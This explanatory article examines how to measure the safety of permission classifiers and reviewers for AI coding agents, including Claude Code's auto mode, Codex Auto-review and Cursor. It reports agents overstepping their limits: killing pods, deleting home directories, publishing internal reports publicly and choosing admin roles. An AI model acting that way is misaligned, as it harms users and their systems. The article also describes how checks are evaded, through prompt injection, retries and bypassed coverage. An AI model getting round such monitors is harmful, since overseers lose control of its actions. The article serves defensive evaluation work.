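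The artificial setting could have distorted the result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because they had no code or data of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% is weak evidence of how well it handles the ambiguous requests in the stress test. The study also has no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%.

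Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It has not published the commands or the context the classifier received with each one. These details alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 75 percentage points, and the study is good evidence that people who approve a long series of prompts stop very little. The study does not show that a classifier is better than an expert who gets three requests a day and has time to read them. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

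The result suggests a problem with the retailer's playbook, in which a person approves 500 drafts before the agent may send email by itself. If email reviewers tire as the testers did, they will catch few errors in the second half of the drafts. The retailer could split the drafts among several people, limit each person to perhaps 30 a day, and mix in a few drafts with a known error. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, 500 approvals in a row would not show that the agent is reliable.

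### Tests with attacks

A deliberate attacker chooses actions that the check is likely to miss. Anthropic hired the AI safety company Apollo Research to test its classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with a second set that Anthropic had no access to. On this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

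The second set alone is better evidence, because the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the second set's miss rate also started at 12%, the published changes would bring it to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%), which is still a clear improvement. But Anthropic published neither the number of attacks nor the false positive rate after the change, and a classifier that simply blocked more of everything would have improved in the same way. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for developing Apollo's test method, so the numbers are better read as preliminary.

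Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. The company wrote 72 scenarios in which a web page or another source contained planted instructions and ran each ten times.

| | With the vendor's check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The last column shows that the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop, though Anthropic presents this result as a success for auto mode. By contrast, Codex's Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from about 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. The comparison is therefore evidence about the models' own resistance to these attacks, and it can't show which company has the better check.

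The zero is also less certain than 720 attempts would suggest, because the ten runs of each scenario are not independent. With 72 independent scenarios, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 4%. Trajectory Labs replaced the vendors' browser tools with its own, so the test excluded the safeguards built into the vendors' tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic's post acknowledges both the tool substitution and the newer release.

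A fixed set of attacks also can't represent an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Three weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his own account, succeeds 80% of the time. This does not contradict the reported zero, because his attack was not among the 72 scenarios. An organisation whose agent reads web pages or email from strangers should assume that somebody can get past the classifier, and should limit what the agent's credentials allow.

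### How other checks make the trade

Codex's sandbox limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model judges only requests to go beyond those limits. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder where it may write, the reviewer doesn't check the deletion. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer can read tool results and look things up, so it could in principle check who owns a job. Reading tool results also exposes it to instructions planted in them.

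In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. They argue that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, so this result also depends on how actions are labelled. OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% for overeager actions cannot be ranked against Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic took its own from real sessions.

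Independent comparisons on the same tasks are only starting to appear. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) tests the security mechanisms of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Qwen Code. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares auto mode with four checks from research projects on 97 tasks, such as paying bills from a simulated bank account.

Most tests count only the actions an agent attempts. Sharma and colleagues instead presented each check with calls the task did not need and recorded whether the check would have allowed them. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment, which should rise to 1,200. The check should allow that change but refuse a change to 0.01 or a payment to a stranger. A wrong call counts for more if it is irreversible or affects other people or money. The weights range from 1 for a needless look at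 the user's own data to 27 for a transfer to someone else.

These are the results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

| Check | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 |
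| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 |

Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls and allowed by far the most unneeded ones. A list of permitted tools for each task, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls. Auto mode would have let through every call needed for 74 of 581 attacks (13%), compared with 16 to 46 of 609 for the others.

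Many unneeded calls are harmless, and Anthropic did not design auto mode to refuse them, so the 30.1% is not a false negative rate. Claude also did not always attempt the call that Sharma and colleagues wanted to test, so they had to test auto mode on a smaller set of calls. With these reservations, the result agrees with Anthropic's own figures from March, in which the second stage reduced interruptions but also made auto mode somewhat less safe.

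The trade-off between refusing legitimate calls and allowing unneeded ones varies among the research checks. Permission Assistant and CaMeL allowed similar shares of unneeded calls, but CaMeL refused six times as many legitimate ones. Progent refused 13.3% of legitimate calls without reducing the number of tasks completed, while Permission Assistant refused fewer legitimate calls but completed fewer tasks. A refusal can end a task if the agent has no other way to proceed, but has almost no effect if the agent has one. A company comparing checks should therefore run its own tasks with and without each check and count how many the agent finishes, as well as measuring the two error rates.

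## Production data, and why a count of blocked actions does not measure safety

In daily use, unlike in a controlled test, nobody knows which actions are unsafe, and a company often has only a log of what its check blocked. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, uses Claude Code in auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that a Gusto team found a denial by auto mode's classifier in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without dragging on legitimate tasks".

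False alarms alone could produce the same 10%. Suppose no action at Gusto was unsafe and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, as in Anthropic's test. If the errors are independent, the share of sessions with at least one block is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, where n is the number of reviewed calls in a session. For n = 26, this is 9.9%.

Vorwerck doesn't report how long the sessions were or what share of the denials were correct. If each session had five reviewed calls, false alarms would affect 2% of sessions, and most of the denials would need another explanation. With 100 calls, false alarms would affect 33%, so the classifier would have to make errors less often at Gusto than it did at Anthropic. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, told Vorwerck that the classifier was right the few times it stopped him, but he is one user. Someone at Gusto could settle much of this by reading 100 randomly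 chosen denials and deciding which were justified.

### What the number of blocks depends on

Let N be the number of reviewed calls, p the base rate, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate. Then

blocked = N[p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

missed = Npm

A hypothetical company's check reviews 100,000 calls a month, of which 0.1% are unsafe. At Anthropic's rates from March (m = 17% and f = 0.4%), the check blocks 483 calls, 83 of them unsafe. The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one thing.

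| | Blocked | Unsafe calls among them | Unsafe calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 483 | 83 | 17 |
| Twice as many unsafe calls | 565 | 166 | 34 |
| Miss rate of 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| False positive rate of 0.8% | 882 | 83 | 17 |
| Check misses every unsafe call | 400 | 0 | 100 |

When the number of unsafe calls doubles, misses double and blocks rise by 17%, so that month would look like a success for the check on a chart of blocked actions. When the miss rate rises to 50%, misses nearly triple, but blocks fall by only 33, or 7%. Few people would notice that fall, and it could easily be chance, because the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 22 even if errors are independent. The check would block 500 calls if it caught every unsafe one and 400 if it caught none.

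A fall to 450 blocks could also mean that the agent attempted fewer unsafe calls. If it attempted 60 instead of 100 and the miss rate stayed at 17%, the check would again block 450 calls but miss only 10, so the same count is compatible with either 10 or 50 misses.

Labelling the blocked calls helps only partly. The company would learn that 83 of the 483 were unsafe, but not how many unsafe calls the check missed. A check that misses 17% of unsafe calls would block 83 out of 100, while one that misses 90% would block 83 out of 830 and let 747 through. The labels determine the product p(1 − m), but not p or m.

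The base rate of unauthorised actions can change even when the classifier does not. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, across four models, two reasoning settings and three harnesses. A company that replaces its agent's model may therefore see many more or fewer blocked actions, and it would be wrong to attribute the difference to the classifier.

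### Retries, stricter rules and targets

Retries inflate the count of blocked actions, as they did for service restarts in the stress test of auto mode. Grouping blocked calls by session and target gives a better estimate of how many separate things the agent tried to do.

A blocked action can also succeed on a retry. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing the classifier in the coding tool Cursor repeatedly on the same case. They looked for split results, such as six approvals and four blocks, which usually meant that the instructions were too vague. If the classifier approves an unsafe action 60% of the time and each decision is independent, an agent that keeps retrying will get the action through within three attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The log could then contain two blocks of an action that still took place, so anyone reading it needs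 to know what the agent did after each block.

Stricter rules raise the count of blocked actions even if the agent behaves as before. *Parallax* (2026) ran the same 50 harmless actions through a check under two settings. The default setting blocked none and the strictest blocked 18. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of the 18 blocks because it misclassified ordinary file operations, emails and web requests as attacks.

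Such differences make counts from different products hard to compare. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and Codex's Auto-review blocks about 1%. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked, a figure Gomes and McPeak reasonably use to show that their classifier interrupts less. None of these percentages measures safety, because the tools send different actions to review and the figures include no labels.

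Setting a target for the count makes it an even worse measure of safety because, as with mean recovery time, people can reach the target without improving what it is meant to measure. A security team that has to report more blocks every quarter can double its false positive rate, which in the example raises the count by 83% without stopping any more harmful actions. A team that has to report fewer blocks can write broader allow rules.

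### Actions that never reach the check

Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review judged the other 720. It refused 7, after which the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. Auto-review covered only 7.2% of the actions, so its log can't be used to measure harm inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, requests to control desktop apps also bypass Auto-review and go to the user.

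Users can lower coverage further. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let every command starting with "python" run outside the sandbox without approval, which is close to having no check. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another Codex session with protections off.

Anthropic published similar data on Claude Code in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default:

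- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, as of June, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- Many of those rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any shell command and another 43% that allow any program in a language such as Python, without specifying whether these are shares of all users or of the users with a rule.

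Suppose the company in the example has the same habits, and its 100,000 reviewed calls are 75% of the total. Another 33,333 calls run with checks bypassed, and 33 of them are unsafe. The check misses 17 unsafe calls, so about two thirds of the 50 unsafe calls that run bypassed the check.

If the company applies the check to every session, blocks rise from 483 to 643 and the number of unsafe calls that run falls from 50 to 23. A rising count can therefore mean that the system has become safer. The count also falls when annoyed users switch the check off, even though more unsafe calls can then run.

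In July 2026, Codex users found that the agent sometimes deleted their entire home directory in sessions with full access and automatic review turned off, as Antipov reports. The agent tried to redefine the variable that points to this directory in order to create a temporary folder, but then deleted the directory itself. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called such cases very rare. A count of blocked actions would include none of these deletions, because nothing was in place to block them.

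Anthropic's figures on bypassed checks predate the new default, so the share of sessions that bypass them has probably fallen since, but not to zero, because users who had already set a different default keep it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, non-interactive runs and agents built with Anthropic's developer kit also start in manual mode. A company therefore has to measure its own coverage from the agents' logs, with a separate figure for irreversible actions.

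People may still be watching an agent when coverage is low. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That approach is reasonable when an agent spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a single call like the one at PocketOS.

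### What a 97% approval rate shows

Manual review has a comparable measure, the share of permission prompts that users approve. Anthropic reports that this share is 97% for Claude Code, up from 93% in its March post. The two figures may come from different groups of users, so the increase is weak evidence that people have become less careful.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively. The 97% approval rate can't establish this by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were for safe commands. Anthropic grants that most of the commands probably are safe. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they read some dialogues. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the design, and few of these apply to a command that lists files.

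The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence. The testers approved 86% of the commands, and because those commands were known to be dangerous, the rejection rate shows how often the testers made the right decision.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions, which is closer to measuring safety than counting blocked actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

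Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate under auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean a safer mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 20 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The pipeline could flag more auto mode sessions if it tends to flag sessions in which the classifier has just blocked something dangerous.

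People also choose the mode to suit the work. Kunsman leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same when the agent's output goes to other teams. Manual sessions may therefore contain more harm because the work is riskier. But someone who switches to manual review for a dangerous task is probably paying more attention than usual, which would make manual approval look better.

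The grading model's errors could also matter. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of sessions in both groups, nearly all of auto mode's 2.4% would be error, and the real difference between the modes would be larger than reported. Errors that depend on the mode are more worrying. In a manual session, the user has approved the harmful command, and the grader has to decide whether approving it counts as asking for it. Anthropic reports no comparison of the grades with human judgements.

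The result is still mildly encouraging for auto mode. A stronger study would assign sessions to the two modes at random and count serious harm per session, whether or not the pipeline had flagged it. It would also include sessions with no checks, since a quarter of users' sessions started that way and auto mode's largest benefit may come from replacing them.

### What counts of blocks are good for

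A count of blocks is easy to collect, available immediately and useful for running the check. It measures friction, since every block makes the agent retry at least once. Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks for permission, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags repeatedly. A harmless command that is flagged often probably needs a narrow allow rule.

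The count also predicts workload. If a person spends two minutes on each of 483 blocked calls, that is 16 hours a month.

Sudden changes in the number of blocked calls are worth investigating, even though the count can't identify their cause. In the example, the check blocks about 16 calls a day. If blocks were independent, a day with more than 28 would be very unusual, but retries come in clusters, so a company should set its alarm from its own history. A jump could come from an attack, a new model, a changed rule or a broken tool that makes the agent try odd workarounds. A day with no blocks should also raise an alarm, because the most likely explanation is that the check isn't running.

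Some blocked actions are near misses, which would have done harm if the check had allowed them. Anthropic describes three from its own use of auto mode. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

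A count would give each of these the same weight as a wrongly blocked web request, but reading them individually shows what to fix. The agent could apparently delete other people's training jobs and grant administrator rights, and a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions would let through about one in six similar attempts. Removing those permissions would be more reliable than depending on the classifier to block the next attempt. A company should therefore confirm each near miss, record what the agent's credentials would have permitted, and treat it as an incident even though it caused no harm.

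### Auditing the allowed actions

The 17 misses in the example are among 99,517 allowed calls. A reviewer who picks allowed calls at random needs a sample of

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 17/99,517) ≈ 17,500

to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. At a minute per call, this takes over 290 hours, and a single miss is far too little to estimate a rate.

Pinterest, a site for sharing images, has the same difficulty with content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its solution. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the risk scores get worse, although the estimate becomes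 less precise.

The company could do the same with its allowed calls. Suppose it classes 2,000 of them as high-risk because they are irreversible or affect production systems, and these include 14 of the 17 misses. Reviewers check 500 high-risk calls and 500 of the others.

| | High-risk calls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed calls | 2,000 | 97,517 |
| Misses among them | 14 | 3 |
| Calls checked | 500 | 500 |
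| Calls that each checked call stands for | 4 | 195 |
| Misses the reviewers can expect to find | 3.5 | 0.015 |

With 1,000 checks instead of 17,500, the reviewers have about a 98% chance of finding at least one miss. They will almost certainly find none among the other calls, but by the 3/n rule, zero misses in 500 checks is still compatible with a miss rate of 0.6%, or 585 missed actions among those 97,517 calls. The company should report the two groups separately, because a combined figure would hide the uncertainty about the larger group.

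Checking every irreversible action may be practical. In Anthropic's February study of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used a model to classify individual calls and could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, so the share at other companies will probably differ.

Complaints and incident reports can't replace sampling. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

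A model can label far more calls than people can, but a low base rate reduces its precision, as it does the classifier's. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are violations and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the items it flags are harmless. In the example, the same model would flag about 100 harmless calls along with the 17 real misses.

A standard correction can subtract the expected false alarms. If r is the share of true violations that the model finds and f its own false positive rate, then

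true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

But the result is very sensitive to f when violations are rare. With r = 100%, a company that thought f was 0.11% when it was really 0.10% would calculate 7 misses instead of 17. So people should read the calls the model flags and a sample of the rest.

Reviewers also need to see what a call did. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed and that were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code with a comment. The other updated a database but also dropped three tables. An auditor who read only the commands would probably have labelled both as harmless. Reports of the commands' effects revealed the damage. One showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. These reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record,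 so they would save the auditor time.

The labelling rules need checking too. *Soei* (2026) used automatic rules to decide whether coding agents had verified their own work. Its first author then read random samples of 30 episodes without knowing the expected answers. One rule had counted copying a file to a server as running it. According to the paper, this error would never have shown up in the overall rates.

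### Planted tests

A planted test is a known unsafe action that the company sends through the live check, with a safeguard that stops it from running even if the check allows it. Planted tests measure the miss rate directly. With 30 planted actions, a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 50% would increase the number of misses from about 5 to about 15. The same rise changed the monthly block count by only 7%.

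Estimating the miss rate precisely takes more planted actions. If the check misses 51 of 300 planted actions, the miss rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 22%.

Planted actions should go through the same system as real ones. Gomes and McPeak ran their test cases through the classifier loop that Cursor uses in production, which also revealed failures such as unreadable answers from the model. When they changed what the classifier should block, they had to relabel or rebuild their test set. A company that skips this step will measure how well its check follows the old policy.

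Planted cases are limited to what people have thought of. Cursor and OpenAI both generate dangerous cases artificially, and neither can know how closely those cases resemble the next real one. New near misses and audit findings should therefore be added to the test set, and some cases should stay hidden from the people who tune the check.

Planted actions also need a label that keeps them out of the ordinary statistics. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor at OpenAI raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding sessions. Many came from OpenAI's own tests, so the total is not a count of real problems. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, but employees report only what they notice, so the monitor could still miss everything that is hard to see.

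### Harm per task and completed tasks

A company wants its agents to finish their work without doing damage, and it can measure both completion and damage. To measure damage, staff weight each harmful action that took effect by its severity, add up the weights and divide by the number of tasks. Dividing by tool calls would be misleading, because an agent that split the same work into twice as many calls would appear twice as safe.

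Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a month. In May it makes 12 minor errors, each with a weight of 1, and one wrong bank transfer with a weight of 27, for a total of 39, or 3.9 per 1,000 tasks. In June it makes 20 minor errors and no serious ones, for a total of 20, or 2.0 per 1,000 tasks. The number of incidents rose from 13 to 20, while the weighted harm fell by about half.

The weights have to grow quickly with severity. If the company added up scores on a scale from 0 to 10, ten trivial errors would count as much as one disaster. A single serious event can dominate the total, so one good month is weak evidence of improvement. The company should therefore list serious events individually. The measure includes only harm that somebody noticed, so it can fall when detection gets worse.

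The other measures should be read alongside task completion, because a check that blocks every call prevents all harm but makes the agent useless. Anthropic reports that among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of this may be because more productive developers adopted it first. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished work, so the company should count tasks whose result someone has verified and in which every required protection was in place.

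### The measures side by side

No measure in this table is sufficient alone. A company that can use only a few should start with coverage, planted tests and an audit of irreversible actions, since these are meant to find the unsafe actions that a block count leaves out.

| Measure | Denominator | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | Reviewed actions | Friction, workload and sudden changes | Retries, stricter rules, wider coverage and more unsafe attempts all raise it |
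| Sessions with a block | All sessions | How many sessions the check affects | Longer sessions raise it even if the check and the agent stay the same |
| Precision | Blocked actions with a label | How often a block was justified | It leaves out misses and falls when the agent gets safer |
| False positive rate | Harmless reviewed actions | How much legitimate work the check stops | Including actions that skip the check lowers it |
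| Approval rate | Prompts shown to people | How often people say yes | Careful and careless users both approve most safe commands |
| Coverage | All actions | How much the check gets to see | A high average can hide irreversible actions that skip the check |
| Miss rate in planted tests | Planted unsafe actions | Whether the check stops known dangers | Real unsafe actions may be harder to recognise |
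| Misses found by audit | Sampled allowed actions, weighted by their chance of selection | What got past the check in real use | Small samples of low-risk actions find nothing, and labels can be wrong |
| Confirmed near misses | Tasks | Which dangerous permissions the agent still has | Better detection raises the number |
| Severity-weighted harm | Tasks | How much damage the agent did | Unnoticed harm is missing, and one event can dominate |
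| Verified task completion | Tasks started | Whether the agent is still useful | Users may stop giving it difficult tasks |
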